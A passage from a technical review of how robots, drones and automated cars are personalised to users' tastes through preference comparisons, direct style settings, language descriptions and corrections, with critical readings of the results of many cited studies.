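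REC makes two further changes to the standard method. During training, the policy gets a random bonus that is larger where the networks disagree, so it explores manoeuvres that the user has not yet judged. Before each round of reward training, REC resets the network that predicts the newest answers worst.

With 1,000 synthetic labels, the researchers compared REC with Preference PPO, a version of Christiano and colleagues' method, and added the changes one at a time:

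| Training method | Best score, average of three runs (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 432.4 ± 190.8 |
| Preference PPO | 238.9 ± 157.5 |
| With uncertain rewards | 281.0 ± 187.4 |
| With uncertain rewards and exploration bonus | 153.9 ± 174.2 |
| Full REC, with network resets | 382.4 ± 80.8 |

REC reached 88.4% of the score achieved with the hand-written reward, compared with 55.2% for Preference PPO. The gap of about 144 points is smaller than the variation among Preference PPO's runs, so three runs are too few to establish how much better REC is. Merk and colleagues attribute the largest individual gains to uncertain rewards and the exploration bonus. That fits their results on a simulated walking robot, but on the drone the score fell when they added the bonus and recovered only when they also added the resets.

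These scores also measure success by the same hand-written reward that produced the labels. They show how well each method recovers a known reward from comparisons, but not whether people would like how the drone flies.

### One person's judgement

In a separate test, a human annotator compared 1,064 pairs of 1.25-second clips and answered "I can't tell" for 64 of them, leaving 1,000 usable labels, including 76 ties. The session took 4 hours 43 minutes, including training. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per answer. At that rate, the answers would have taken 53 to 89 minutes, so computation probably took up much of the session.

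The annotator agreed with the hand-written reward on 561 of the 924 untied pairs (60.7%), compared with about 50% expected by chance. The annotator had written that reward, so misunderstanding the task does not explain the disagreement. Merk and colleagues attribute it to qualities such as smoothness, timing and visual impression, which people see in a whole manoeuvre but which are hard to score moment by moment. The annotator also couldn't see some of what the reward measures, including how jerky the commands were, and which flight looks best may depend on the camera angle.

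Some of the disagreement may be noise. The software chose some of the pairs because its networks' predictions for them differed, and some of these pairs were probably close in quality. Having the annotator judge a few pairs twice would show how consistent the answers were.

The study shows that a hand-written reward can miss what a person values, even when that person wrote it. Because it had only one annotator, it can't show that users differ. That would require several people to judge the same clips, which the researchers leave for future work.

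The policies also worked outside the simulator. Merk and colleagues tried four of them on a 220-gram drone without further training, and it flew repeated powerloops with each one, including the one trained on human labels. They also trained a policy to fly a vertical figure of eight using only a person's comparisons, with no hand-written reward and no changes to the training settings, and the real drone flew this too. They see this as a way for non-experts to specify new manoeuvres, although the annotator in the main experiment was an expert. They do not report whether viewers preferred the flights trained on human labels.

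### Drones that film people

Taste also matters in drone filming. In *Can a Robot Become a Movie Director?*, Gschwindt, Camci and colleagues (2019) trained a drone to choose every six seconds whether to film a walking person from the left, right, front or back. They trained one policy with a hand-written reward and another with ratings from members of the laboratory, who gave each stretch of simulated film one to five stars.

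Ten viewers then ranked clips from both policies and from two simple ones. On a scale from 0 to 10, the policy with the hand-written reward averaged 8.2 and the one trained on ratings averaged 7.1. Always filming from behind scored 3.8, and choosing at random scored 0.9. The policy with the hand-written reward scored higher than the one trained on ratings in one scene (10.0 to 5.0) and lower in another (5.3 to 9.0). A hand-written reward can therefore sometimes do better than human feedback, at least when the feedback is limited. The drone's real flight used a policy trained on the hand-written reward.

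Gschwindt and colleagues say that viewers' opinions were sharply divided in some cases, and they attribute dips in the ratings during training to differences in taste among the raters. But they combined everyone's star ratings to train one policy, so the drone did not learn to film to each viewer's taste.

In *Batteries, camera, action!*, Bonatti, Bucker and colleagues (2020) let users choose a drone's filming style with words such as "calm", "exciting" or "revealing". To learn what the words mean, they had 500 online workers compare pairs from a set of 200 simulated videos and say which was calmer, more exciting and so on. A model then converted the words into camera settings, so that a request for a calmer shot, for example, makes the drone circle more slowly. In tests that included 28 clips from a real drone, viewers' ratings of a style generally rose with the strength requested.

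The workers, however, were judging what the words mean rather than which video they liked better. Bonatti and colleagues also pooled the answers, so "calm" produces the same shot for every user. Some earlier drones that learned filming styles from aerial videos were no more personal. Each model could imitate only one style, according to *One-Shot Imitation Filming of Human Motion Videos* (2019).

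Some newer systems don't use human comparisons. In *Agentic Aerial Cinematography* (2025), a vision-language model compares simulated camera views before the flight, and in *AeroDPO* (2026), a simulator generates the preferred and rejected flights. This saves human effort and suits the obstacle avoidance that *AeroDPO* teaches, because a simulator can detect collisions, but neither method can show what a particular user likes.

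Research on how people want drones to fly near them is also inconclusive. *Beyond the Plane* (2025) lists experiments with conflicting results. Two found no significant preference about a drone's height, one found that people came closer to a drone at 1.2 metres than at 1.8 metres, and another found that people preferred heights between the chest and the eyes. The experiments may have used different drones and settings, so the conflict is weak evidence that individuals' preferences differ.

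None of these drone studies had several users each train a policy and then compared the results. Menn and colleagues' backflip experiment comes closest, but its three participants tuned two numbers instead of training a network. There is therefore no direct evidence yet that learning a separate neural reward for each drone user is worthwhile.

### Tuning a car towards an aggressive style

With cars, companies can start from a policy that already drives well and use human feedback to adjust its style. Li, Ren and colleagues did this with data from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Their system, TrajHF, starts with a network trained on recordings of ordinary driving. The network uses camera images, laser scans and the car's recent movements to generate many possible paths for the next four seconds.

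To find situations where style matters, the researchers used moments when drivers had taken over from the automated system. They sorted these takeovers into six classes, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative", and used them to develop rules for finding similar scenes. Software marked the key moments, and people checked a random sample. The dataset contains 4,489 clips of aggressive driving, such as overtaking in the opposite lane.

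In each scene, the network proposes eight paths. The reward for each path depends on how close it is to the one the human driver took:

R = −0.5 × average distance from the human path − 0.5 × distance from its end point

Li and colleagues use a slightly modified measure of distance that is less sensitive to large errors. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each path's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If three paths had rewards of −1, −2 and −3, their adjusted scores would be about 1.2, 0 and −1.2. Training makes high-scoring paths more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A small extra term helps keep the network's behavior close to what it was before, so that it can still handle ordinary driving.

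TrajHF therefore uses human feedback without learning a reward from comparisons. It is closer to copying, with takeovers helping to select which driving to copy. The reward may also fail to capture the intended driving style. Li and colleagues note that distance from a human path is a poor measure of aggressiveness, because a car can overtake on a path far from the human's. They had people judge the results for this reason, but still trained with the distance-based reward.

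Five professional annotators compared the tuned and original networks in 199 scenes without knowing which was which. They rated the tuned network at least as good as the original at driving aggressively in 75.2% of cases, compared with 65.3% for a network trained on the same clips by ordinary imitation. These percentages include ties, so the annotators preferred the original to the tuned network in about a quarter of cases but did not necessarily prefer the tuned one in the rest. The researchers had picked scenes where the original departed clearly from the aggressive style, which left the most room for improvement.

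The tuning narrowed the range of paths the network proposed. On ordinary drives, its paths were on average 13% closer to the human path than before, but the closest of them was 59% further away. A narrower range helps a car settle on one style, but it would make the tuned network a worse starting point for a passenger who wants a different one.

Li and colleagues trained the path generator for NavSim, a benchmark of safe and efficient driving, without any of the carmaker's data. Its score of 94.0 on that benchmark does not measure personal style either.

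TrajHF fits a group's style rather than an individual's. It pools clips from many drivers under the label "aggressive" and averages the annotators' judgements to reduce the influence of individual taste. The annotators judged whether a path was aggressive, not whether they would want to ride in the car. A company could repeat the process for a few more styles, each with its own set of clips, but a single driver would take a long time to produce the thousands of clips needed.

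## Letting users set the style directly

A passenger who is late for a train knows they want a faster ride, but a car that learns only from comparisons has to infer this by showing them pairs of merges and asking which they prefer. Supporters of direct setting consider this needlessly indirect. They want engineers to train one policy that can drive in many styles, so that each user can pick a style and change it at any time.

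This moves the work of training from the user to the manufacturer, which does it once for everybody. Preset modes have the same advantage, but they offer only a few fixed combinations. A policy with continuous settings could serve a driver who wants to go fast but stay in one lane.

### One policy for many styles

The usual technique is multi-objective reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning combines everything that matters into one reward before training starts. The multi-objective version keeps several rewards separate, such as one for speed and one for comfort, and trains the policy as follows:

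1. Draw a random preference vector, a list of numbers that says how much each reward counts.
2. Give the vector to the policy as an input, along with what the car senses.
3. Let the policy drive, multiply each reward by its number in the vector, and add up the results.
4. Adjust the policy to increase this total, then begin again with a new vector.

By the end of training, the policy has driven under many different vectors. The user then supplies the vector, and changing it alters the driving immediately, without retraining.

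The two riders' weights in the merging example already form such vectors if comfort is treated as the negative of discomfort. One recorded merge can help train the policy for both riders, because each rider's vector gives the merge a different total reward. Some algorithms therefore replay old experience with new vectors.

However, the numbers in a vector can be hard to interpret. Suppose a slider sets the weight on speed, and the remaining weight goes to comfort. With the three manoeuvres from the earlier example, the car waits if the weight on speed is below 0.43, merges gently between 0.43 and 0.57, and merges abruptly above 0.57. Moving the slider from 0 to 0.4 changes nothing at this merge, but a small move near the middle can change the manoeuvre twice.

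### Four settings in a driving simulator

Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, applied this technique to a car in CARLA, a simulator of city traffic. The policy receives a camera image in which the simulator has labeled what each part shows, such as road or vehicle. It also receives the car's movements, its last three commands, the speed limit and the direction of the next point on the route.

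A core reward covers driving skills that the user cannot turn off, such as making progress, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. Four more rewards describe style, and the preference vector sets their weights. The reward for speed, for example, is

1.75 − 1.75 × |target speed − actual speed| / target speed

where the target depends on the speed limit. The core reward also encourages speed on a clear road and penalises abrupt steering, so part of the style stays fixed whatever the user chooses.

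Surmann and colleagues tested each setting by raising its weight from 0 to 1 in six steps and running 20 drives at each step, with random values for the other weights. In the results below, jerk is how quickly acceleration changes.

| Setting | What it rewards | Effect of raising its weight |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Staying close to the target speed | Higher speed |
| Comfort | Gradual changes in speed, acceleration and controls | Lower speed, less jerk |
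| Aggressiveness | Strong acceleration and sharp turning | More acceleration, more jerk |
| Efficiency | Light use of the throttle at a moderate speed | Less acceleration, no significant change in speed |

The differences were also clear at a single T-junction. The car reached 4.1 metres per second with all the weight on speed, but averaged about 2 with all the weight on comfort. Sideways acceleration in the turn peaked at 4.2 metres per second squared under the aggressive setting and 0.9 under the comfortable one.

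The car did not drive well, though. The best version that Surmann and colleagues tried completed 57% of a route on average. Its driving score, which also takes off points for collisions and other violations, was 42%, and this fell to 23% with ordinary colour images. The researchers left traffic lights out of the task, so the car ignored them. The averages cover 540 preference vectors, so they do not show whether the car drove worse in some styles than in others. The researchers also did not train a comparison car for one fixed style, so it is unclear how much of the poor driving came from learning many styles.

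Experiments with indoor robots suggest that letting users adjust a robot's priorities need not make it much worse at its task. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated robot to find objects in houses, with adjustable weights on finishing quickly, taking a short path, exploring the house, seeing many objects and staying safe. With equal weights, it found the object in 60% of trials, compared with 61% for a robot trained on one fixed reward.

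The weights made a bigger difference. The robot succeeded in 68% of trials when exploring the house had priority and in 50% when safety did. It stopped after an average of 52 steps with safety first, compared with 159 with exploration first, so it probably often stopped too early. A user who asked this robot to be careful would also get one that failed more often, and could not tell this from the setting's name.

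No people took part in Surmann and colleagues' study. Wang and colleagues later compared the method with their own system, which learns from questionnaires and recordings. Surmann and colleagues' method imitated individual drivers much less closely, and human evaluators rated its similarity to the drivers at only 3.5 to 6.2 out of 10. But the researchers calculated each driver's weights for speed and comfort from driving data instead of letting the drivers set them. The test therefore shows that two weights are too few to imitate a person's driving, but not whether that person could set them to get a ride they like.

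### A map of styles

Surmann and colleagues had to decide in advance what counts as comfort or aggressiveness. *PECAN* (Nemlekar, Ramirez Sanchez and Losey, 2024) instead learns the settings from recordings. It produces a small map on which each point is a style, and the user clicks a point to see the car drive that way.

One network compresses each recording into a code that represents the task, such as crossing an intersection. Another compresses it into a position on the map. A third rebuilds the recording from both, and training reduces the error in the rebuilt recordings. People also label the most extreme examples, such as fast driving with short gaps, using the same label for a style across tasks. A second term in the training loss pushes examples with different labels into different corners of the map. Milder styles tend to end up between the corners, and each point should represent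 the same style in every task.

In the driving version, the map was a square covering top speed and the smallest distance to other cars. Nemlekar and colleagues trained it on 24 simulated drives for two tasks, following a car on a highway and crossing an intersection. They compared it with software that infers a style from comparisons and chooses each query to be as informative as possible. Participants had to get within 15 kilometres per hour and 5 feet of a speed and a distance that the researchers had picked at random.

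| | No practice | Ten minutes' practice with each method |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 others |
| Average clicks on the map | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Average comparisons | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| Participants who preferred the map | 7 | 9 |

Without practice, the difference between 6.1 and 7.2 was not statistically significant. With practice, people needed significantly fewer attempts with the map, matched the target more closely and found the map easier to use. Many began by clicking on a few distant points to learn how the map worked, then moved towards the target in small steps. Some people answering comparisons got stuck. One needed more speed and less distance, but the software often offered only more of both or less of both.

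The researchers gave the comparison software the two true features, speed and distance, while the map had to learn them from recordings, which makes the map's results more impressive. In other ways, the test favoured the map. A user can pick any style on the map with one click, but would need about eight perfect answers to single out one of the comparison software's 176 styles. The tolerance reduced the number of answers needed but didn't remove the comparison software's disadvantage.

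A bigger limitation is that participants were looking for an assigned style, not one they liked. They knew the target speed and distance, so after each click they could work out which way to move on the map. A passenger who only feels uneasy has no such target. If a passenger knows the speed and distance they want, two labelled sliders would be simpler than either method. Several participants complained that the map's axes had no labels or that equal moves did not have equal effects. A learned map would be most useful for styles that are hard to describe with a few familiar quantities, but this experiment did not test such styles.

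The map also becomes harder to build as styles become more complex. A map of two qualities needs labelled examples for four corners, and a map of three needs them for eight. The network that rebuilds recordings receives only the task and the style, so unlike Surmann and colleagues' policy, it cannot react to unexpected traffic.

### Using comparisons to find a setting

Direct setting and learning from comparisons can use the same flexible policy. Engineers train it once, and the software then uses a few comparisons to select its numerical settings, which the user does not have to understand. This avoids training a new policy after each round of answers.

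Dance and Choi (2020), at Naver Labs Europe, did this with a robot that delivers drinks in a café. Its policy takes seven settings. Four cap its speed and acceleration when moving forward and when turning. The other three set the shortest acceptable time to a collision, the penalty for going below it and the penalty for an emergency stop. In simulation, this policy earned nearly as much reward as policies trained separately for particular settings.

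The software models how much people will like each combination of settings. It then has them compare two combinations, one it predicts they will like and one they might like more. Because it searches the settings directly, it can choose a firm speed limit, which is hard to impose through a reward function.

Five people each answered 20 queries, then watched videos of the robot. In 28 of 30 comparisons, they preferred the chosen settings to random ones from a range that an expert considered reasonable. Random settings are an easy standard to beat, but the experiment shows that comparisons can tune a flexible policy without retraining. It doesn't show that each person would get a robot to their own taste, because the software pooled everyone's answers to find one combination for the whole café.

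Hwang and colleagues tried several ways of choosing the weights for their house-searching robot. In one, people compared two groups of trajectories, each produced with a single set of weights. Seeing several examples makes it easier to tell a careful robot from one that avoided a chair by chance. Other people compared single trajectories or demonstrated the task. In another method, a large language model turned one written instruction into weights.

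The researchers then described a situation, such as searching a house at night without waking a child. They showed people one trajectory meant for that situation and another meant for a different one. Someone choosing at random would pick the right trajectory half the time.

| How the weights were chosen | Trajectories watched | Right trajectory preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 25 comparisons of groups of two | 100 | 65.0% |
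| One written instruction | 0 | 60.0% |
| One demonstration | 0 | 55.6% |
| 50 comparisons of single trajectories | 100 | 55.2% |

Comparing groups worked best, but one sentence did better than 50 ordinary comparisons. All these percentages are fairly close to chance, so viewers often could not tell which behaviour suited the situation, or disagreed with the researchers about it. They were also judging a described situation instead of saying how they would want a robot to behave in their own home.

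### Saying it in words

With ordinary language, users don't have to deal with numbers and can say when a preference applies. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* describes a robot that accepts requests such as keeping further from people when a room is crowded. A vision-language model identifies the type of room, the lighting, nearby objects and whether people are present. A language model turns the request into a written rule, which the user can read and correct. Another language model uses the scene and the stored rules to produce four weights for the robot's policy, one each for a short route, distance from objects, distance from people and speed.

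In a user study, 24 people wrote preferences for pictures of indoor scenes and rated the rules that two language models produced from them. The better model's rules averaged 6.35 on a seven-point scale for ease of interpretation. The researchers did not run these people's settings on a robot, so the ratings show that the rules were clear but not whether people would like the robot's behaviour.

In separate tests on a real robot, with five runs for each setting, the robot's average distance from people rose from 1.01 to 1.25 metres in an office and from 1.42 to 2.01 metres in a home when it had instructions to stay away from them. In the home, its average speed also fell from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second.

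The setting for an efficient route shortened the robot's path in the home from 3.26 to 2.96 metres, which is what its designers meant by efficiency, but the robot again averaged only 0.09 metres per second. At the robot's average speeds, the trip would take about 33 seconds with this setting instead of 14, which would disappoint a user in a hurry. Translating users' requests from ordinary language into a preference vector does not remove this problem, because each request must still be matched to one of the qualities the policy knows.

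The system took an average of nearly ten seconds to interpret the scene, about six to update the rules and about three to produce the numbers. The policy keeps steering in the meantime, but it may be using settings for a room the robot has already left. If the vision-language model fails to detect a person, a rule about people may not take effect.

### Whether users know which setting they want

The main objection to letting users set the style directly is that people may not know what they want until they have experienced it. Participants in Basu and colleagues' study often misjudged their own driving style, so some people would probably choose badly from a list of descriptions. However, users can try a setting and correct it.

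People have also been able to set the style of other machines directly. In *Optometrist's Algorithm for Personalizing Robot-Human Handovers* (2023), participants adjusted how a robot handed them an object, including its speed and the height of the handover. They took 10 to 12 minutes and about 19 steps, with two handovers at each step, and rated the workload as low. The values they chose differed from person to person. Many also wanted the robot to let go at a lighter pull than its controller allowed, so the range of settings engineers provide can prevent users from getting the style they want.

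In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 11 people walked on a treadmill wearing a hip exoskeleton, a motorised device that assists walking, and adjusted four of its timings with a remote control. They took 10.9 minutes on average and tried a median of 30.5 settings. Their choices differed by up to 22.5% of a stride. Walking with the chosen settings took 16.6% less energy than walking with the motors providing no assistance.

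Shifting the timings by up to 8% of a stride made no significant difference to energy use. Participants may have chosen partly for comfort, or stopped once a setting felt good enough. Schäfer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with an ankle exoskeleton in which people reliably found the same preferred settings without knowing their values, which suggests that such choices are not arbitrary.

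These results may not carry over to cars. Someone wearing an exoskeleton feels a new setting within a few steps, and participants spent only about 19 seconds on each. A passenger might wait several minutes for the next merge, and the traffic would be different each time. Trying 30 merging styles could take weeks of commuting. A simulated preview would be quicker, but the passenger could not feel the acceleration. Comparisons of real rides also involve long waits and changing traffic, although software can choose which rides to compare.

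Such help matters more when settings interact. In Schäfer and colleagues' study, participants changed only one timing at a time in 97.5% of their adjustments. A passenger who does this might try a higher speed, dislike it, and never discover that they would like it with a longer gap to the car ahead. The researchers suggest guiding users through the options, which comparisons could do.

Adding more settings does not always help. Mo and colleagues ran their learning method with three weights, for speed, acceleration and motion sickness, and then with only two. The three-weight version gave the best average result in just one of nine simulated cases. Acceleration causes motion sickness, so those two weights can partly substitute for each other. For one simulated passenger, the learned weight on sickness was 0.806 when the passenger was not very prone to motion sickness and 0.027 when the passenger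 was highly prone. A real passenger who gets carsick easily would probably turn up the sickness setting, and would have no way of knowing that the acceleration setting might have the same effect.

### An experiment to compare asking with direct setting

None of these driving studies tested whether people get a better ride by setting the style themselves or by comparing pairs of rides. A fair test would give both methods the same flexible policy, range of styles and amount of time. Each participant would look for a ride they like, once with labelled sliders and once with comparisons, on different days and in random order. Limiting the time would be fairer than limiting the number of clicks or answers, because someone can move a slider in a second but has to watch two rides to compare them.

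Each participant would then ride in both resulting styles and in the factory style, without knowing which was which, on roads they had not used for tuning. Repeating the tuning a few weeks later would show whether each method gives the same person a similar style again. If 60% of people prefer one method's result, detecting this reliably would take about 200 participants, far more than the ten in each of Nemlekar and colleagues' driving experiments.

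The researchers should also ask which method people would rather use. Some of Nemlekar and colleagues' participants preferred comparisons because they could "just observe and then decide". They might accept a slightly worse ride to avoid searching for a better one.

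## How little feedback is enough for a new user

A passenger on a ten-minute ride will not label a thousand clips, as the annotator in the acrobatic drone study did over nearly five hours, and neither will most people who have just bought a household robot. Choosing informative queries reduces the number of answers needed, and a machine can also skip questions about things it could learn in another way. A new user should not have to teach a car to stay on the road, and may want much the same things as earlier users. The user may also be able to state in one sentence a preference that the software would need dozens of comparisons to infer.

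Most of the evidence comes from service robots, especially robot arms that feed people. Everyone wants the arm to bring the spoon to their mouth without spilling, but people may prefer different speeds and paths.

### Separating the task from the user's way of doing it

Preference-based reinforcement learning often starts with an untrained policy, so the first answers go towards teaching basic skills instead of the user's taste.

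Liu and Chen (2022), in *Task Decoupling in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Human-Robot Interaction*, therefore have engineers write a rough task reward, which is simply minus the distance between the spoon and the mouth. The policy maximises

reward = λ × task reward + reward learned from comparisons

where λ falls steadily to zero during training. In one version it starts at 15. With the spoon 0.2 metres from the mouth, the task reward then contributes −3 at the start of training, −1.5 halfway through and nothing at the end. The robot gets help finding the mouth early on, and the user's preferences count for more later.

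In simulation, this method did almost as well as training on the true reward. It still worked when 10% of the answers were wrong. However, a program gave all 50,000 answers. One person would need 42 to 69 hours to give that many, at three to five seconds each.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning*, start with a policy that can already feed people and leave it unchanged. Their method, PbARL, works as follows:

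1. Train a reward network on one user's comparisons.
2. Run the existing policy in simulation, and in each state record ten actions it might take, from most to least likely.
3. Train a second network to modify these actions. One part of its loss keeps each action close to the original, and another brings the policy's order of preference closer to the user's.
4. Place this network after the policy, so that it adjusts every action before the robot carries it out.

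The researchers first tested PbARL on three simulated users, each with 5,000 synthetic labels. The cautious user minded fast movement twice as much as the neutral one, and the impatient user half as much. The robot succeeded at feeding them in the following percentages of 500 new situations:

| Method | Neutral user | Cautious user | Impatient user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing policy, not personalised | 92% | 90% | 89% |
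| Liu and Chen's method | 41% | 42% | 39% |
| Retraining the existing policy on the user's reward | 73% | 69% | 75% |
| PbARL | 88% | 83% | 84% |

Liu and Chen's method did much worse here than in their own experiment, probably because it had a tenth as many labels, although the robot and the simulated preferences were also different. PbARL lost only a little of the original skill and scored highest on preferences for all three users. However, the researchers calculated the preference scores with the learned reward networks, so any mistakes in the networks would affect the scores.

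Eight people then tried the method with a real robot arm. Each compared ten pairs of feeding attempts in person and 190 pairs on video. They later tried three versions of the robot in random order and rated them from 1 to 5. PbARL scored significantly higher than the original policy and the retrained one for satisfaction and personalisation. Participants found the retrained policy more personal than the original but no more satisfying. For example, it might slow down for a cautious user but then stop with the spoon too far from their mouth.

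With 200 answers each, people got a robot they liked better. The study does not show that each person needed their own version, because nobody tried a robot trained on another participant's answers. If all eight participants wanted gentler movements, one gentler policy might have pleased them just as much.

### Catastrophic reward forgetting

A similar loss of skill can begin in the reward function. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) trained a reward network for closing a drawer and then updated it with 200 synthetic labels that favoured approaching from the right. The updated network gave high rewards to only a narrow range of behaviour. A policy trained on it avoided the left side but could push the table instead of the drawer. The researchers call this catastrophic reward forgetting.

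The network can lose preferences it learned earlier because an update can change every number in it, while the new labels cover only a few situations. The network can fit those labels in many ways, and most of them also change the rewards for situations the labels don't cover. For example, nothing in the new labels preserves the reward for a closed drawer.

The remedy in *FLoRA* is to freeze the original network and train a small addition to each hidden layer. For a layer with a table of weights W, the calculation becomes

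output = W × input + B × A × input

W stays fixed, and training changes only A and B. If W is 256 by 256, it contains 65,536 numbers. With the researchers' setting, B is 256 by 16 and A is 16 by 256, so together they contain 8,192 numbers, an eighth as many. B starts at zero, so the reward is unchanged until training on the user's answers changes B. There are still far more adjustable numbers than answers, but they can change the reward in fewer ways than training all of W could.

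After 200 new labels, a policy trained with the small addition scored 3,576 on closing the drawer, compared with 2,971 after updating the whole network. But it scored worse on style, at −94 compared with −18, where 0 is best. After 400 labels, it scored better on both. Protecting the original task can therefore slow down learning a new style when there are very few labels.

Marta and colleagues also used 100 synthetic labels to teach a four-legged robot to approach a person from a particular side. They compared three methods on a real robot, with 20 trials for each. One was SURF, an earlier method that makes extra labels for pairs where its reward networks predict the preference with high confidence.

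| Method | Came within 0.5 m of the goal | Near collisions | Average closest distance to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small addition (FLoRA) | 65% | 10% | 0.59 m |
| SURF | 75% | 40% | 1.13 m |
| Updating the whole reward network | 10% | 20% | 0.61 m |

The gap between 65% and 10% exaggerates the forgetting in this test. Judging by the average distances, the robot with the fully updated reward often stopped just outside the half-metre limit. The difference in near collisions is more worrying, although 10% and 40% of 20 trials are only two and eight cases.

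No users took part in these experiments. The few new labels also came after earlier training on 5,000 labels for the simulated drawer task and 20,000 for pressing a button. A manufacturer would have to complete that training before the first customer could benefit.

### Learning from earlier users

Engineers can prepare a machine to learn quickly, rather than only preserve what it already knows. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) train a reward model on many earlier tasks and then adapt it to a similar new task with a few comparisons. This is meta-learning, in which training searches for a starting point from which the model can learn a new task with little data. For personalisation, each earlier user can be treated as a task.

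Huang, Luo and Liu (2021), in *Meta Preference Learning for Fast User Adaptation in Human-Supervisory Multi-Robot Deployments*, did this for a group of five simulated drones searching an earthquake site. A network chooses their speed, height, spacing and distance from obstacles according to the situation. The user corrects each setting by asking for more, less or no change. Training then repeats three steps:

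1. Take ten simulated users and give each a copy of the same network.
2. Update each copy with a few instructions from its user.
3. Change the shared starting network so that similar updates will work better next time.

In one version, called Reptile, the last step moves the starting network part of the way towards the average of the updated copies. Suppose one number in the network starts at 4.0, and the updated copies for three users have 5.0, 4.4 and 3.2 in its place. Their average is 4.2, so if the network moves half of the way, the next round starts from 4.1. Another version measures the errors each updated copy makes when predicting further answers from the same user, and adjusts the starting network to reduce them.

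About 20 volunteers helped define three styles: aggressive, medium and reserved. The researchers generated some 20,000 simulated preferences from these styles and tested the system on another 30, which they based on the volunteers' suggestions and their own knowledge of the task. Each period of correction lasted 12.6 steps on average, compared with 21.9 for a network without meta-learning. But the simulated users all came from the same three groups, which makes adapting to them easier than adapting to someone with an unusual combination of preferences.

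The earlier example of the two riders shows what such a person might face. One "wait" about a drive with five merges raised the probability of rider 2 from 50% to 88%. If the car had learned from earlier passengers to expect only 5% of people to resemble rider 2, the same answer would raise the probability to just 28%. A second "wait" would raise it to 74%, and a third to 95%. Learning from other people therefore reduces the number of questions for typical users but adds a few for unusual ones.

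Wang and colleagues object that meta-learning requires extra human effort before it can help anyone. This is a serious problem for a laboratory, but less of one for a company with many customers. If a thousand users each answered 20 questions, the company would have 20,000 comparisons, although it would have to record who gave each one.

### Letting a language model give the answers

Some of the same researchers tried to remove nearly all of the comparisons. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *PrefCLM*, have large language models write programs that compare trajectories in place of the user:

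1. Ten copies of GPT-4o receive a description of the task, the robot's measurements and the user's wishes, such as a request to move slowly.
2. Each writes a program that scores a whole trajectory. They differ in what they measure and how much each quality counts.
3. An expert compares 15 pairs of trajectories, and the system discards programs that disagree too much with the expert.
4. The remaining programs score every new pair, and the system combines their scores into one label, which it uses as if a person had given it.
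5. The user watches the robot and comments. The language models revise their programs, and the system labels the old pairs again.

The system combines the scores with Dempster-Shafer theory, which allows part of each program's belief to remain undecided. Suppose two programs score clip A over clip B by 55 to 45, and a third scores B over A by 90 to 10. A majority vote would choose A, but with the settings in *PrefCLM*, the combined belief is 82% for B and 17% for A, because the third program's scores are much further apart. This is useful if clear scores reflect good evidence, but one badly written program could also outweigh two sensible ones. Ten copies of the same language model may also make the same mistake, and no way of combining their scores would correct it.

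On six simulated tasks, with 600 to 5,000 machine-made labels each, the method generally did about as well as training on labels from expert-written rewards. Ten people then used it to personalise a real feeding arm. Each described what they wanted and commented on the robot's behaviour three times, after successive training rounds of about two hours each. They were significantly more satisfied with the result than with the original policy, and they also preferred it to a version that relied on a single language model.

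Participants in the PbARL experiment answered 200 questions each, whereas these people gave one description and three rounds of comments. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same users, so it isn't clear whether the extra effort of comparing clips produces a better robot. When users cannot describe what bothers them, a few comparisons could supplement the comments.

### Learning from corrections

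Drivers already give feedback when they take over from an automated car. A takeover shows what the driver wanted at that moment, and the software can learn more from it by also considering what the car was about to do.

In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), the software predicts the car's path for the next second and shows it on a screen. If the path looks bad, the person takes control. The software then treats the person's action as better than the car's at the next few predicted positions too, and adds a comparison for each. Training makes the person's action more likely at those positions and the car's less likely. The policy is also trained to imitate the person's driving directly.

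The comparisons help with states that a good driver rarely enters. If the person steers away from a parked car early, their recording doesn't show what to do when the parked car is much closer. The predicted path supplies those states. But a correction doesn't stay right for long, since a sharp turn that avoids an obstacle now could send the car off the road a second later. In the driving simulator, the method worked best when it extended each correction over four steps, or 0.4 seconds.

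With a person supervising, the car completed 76% of test drives after 10,000 training steps. The person controlled 2,900 of those steps. The next best method reached 46% and needed 4,900 steps of human control. The session took 12 minutes. In a separate test with a program supervising, the success rate was 81% with the comparisons and 42% with imitation alone, so the predicted states evidently helped.

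This is a small amount of human time for teaching a car to drive, but the experiment taught the car to drive competently, not to match a person's style. A passenger would not accept having to steer for 29% of the session. For learning style, the reason for a takeover also matters. A driver may brake because the gap feels too short, because they have seen a hazard, or because they want to stop at a shop. Cai and colleagues treat every intervention as a sign that the car's planned action was wrong, so the stop at the shop would be misleading evidence about how the driver likes the car to brake.

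Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RESPOND*, ask the driver directly for corrections and store them as rules, without retraining a network. Their simulated car divides the road around it into a grid of three lanes and five sections, and gives each cell a risk from 0 to 3. When the car proposes an action, the driver sees the grid and can choose a different one. If the car plans to keep its lane and the driver says "accelerate", the software might store the rule "accelerate when the risk in front is below 0.6", on a scale where 1 is the highest. The car applies the rule in similar traffic patterns, but only when the overall risk is below 0.75.

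About 20 decisions with feedback were enough to teach the car a "sporty" style. In that style, it completed 80% of its drives without a collision, compared with 100% in the default style on the same road. The car applied the rules only when risk was low, but accelerating on a quiet stretch can still lead to danger a few seconds later. Quick learning also makes it easy to generalise too far. If a driver asks the car to accelerate because they are late one morning, it may store a rule that still applies at the weekend. Drivers can at least read a stored rule and delete it, which they cannot do with a change spread across a neural network.

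### What users could realistically provide

These studies ask for very different amounts of feedback. The table below includes some of the earlier experiments for comparison.

| Study | Machine | Kind of feedback | Amount per user | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
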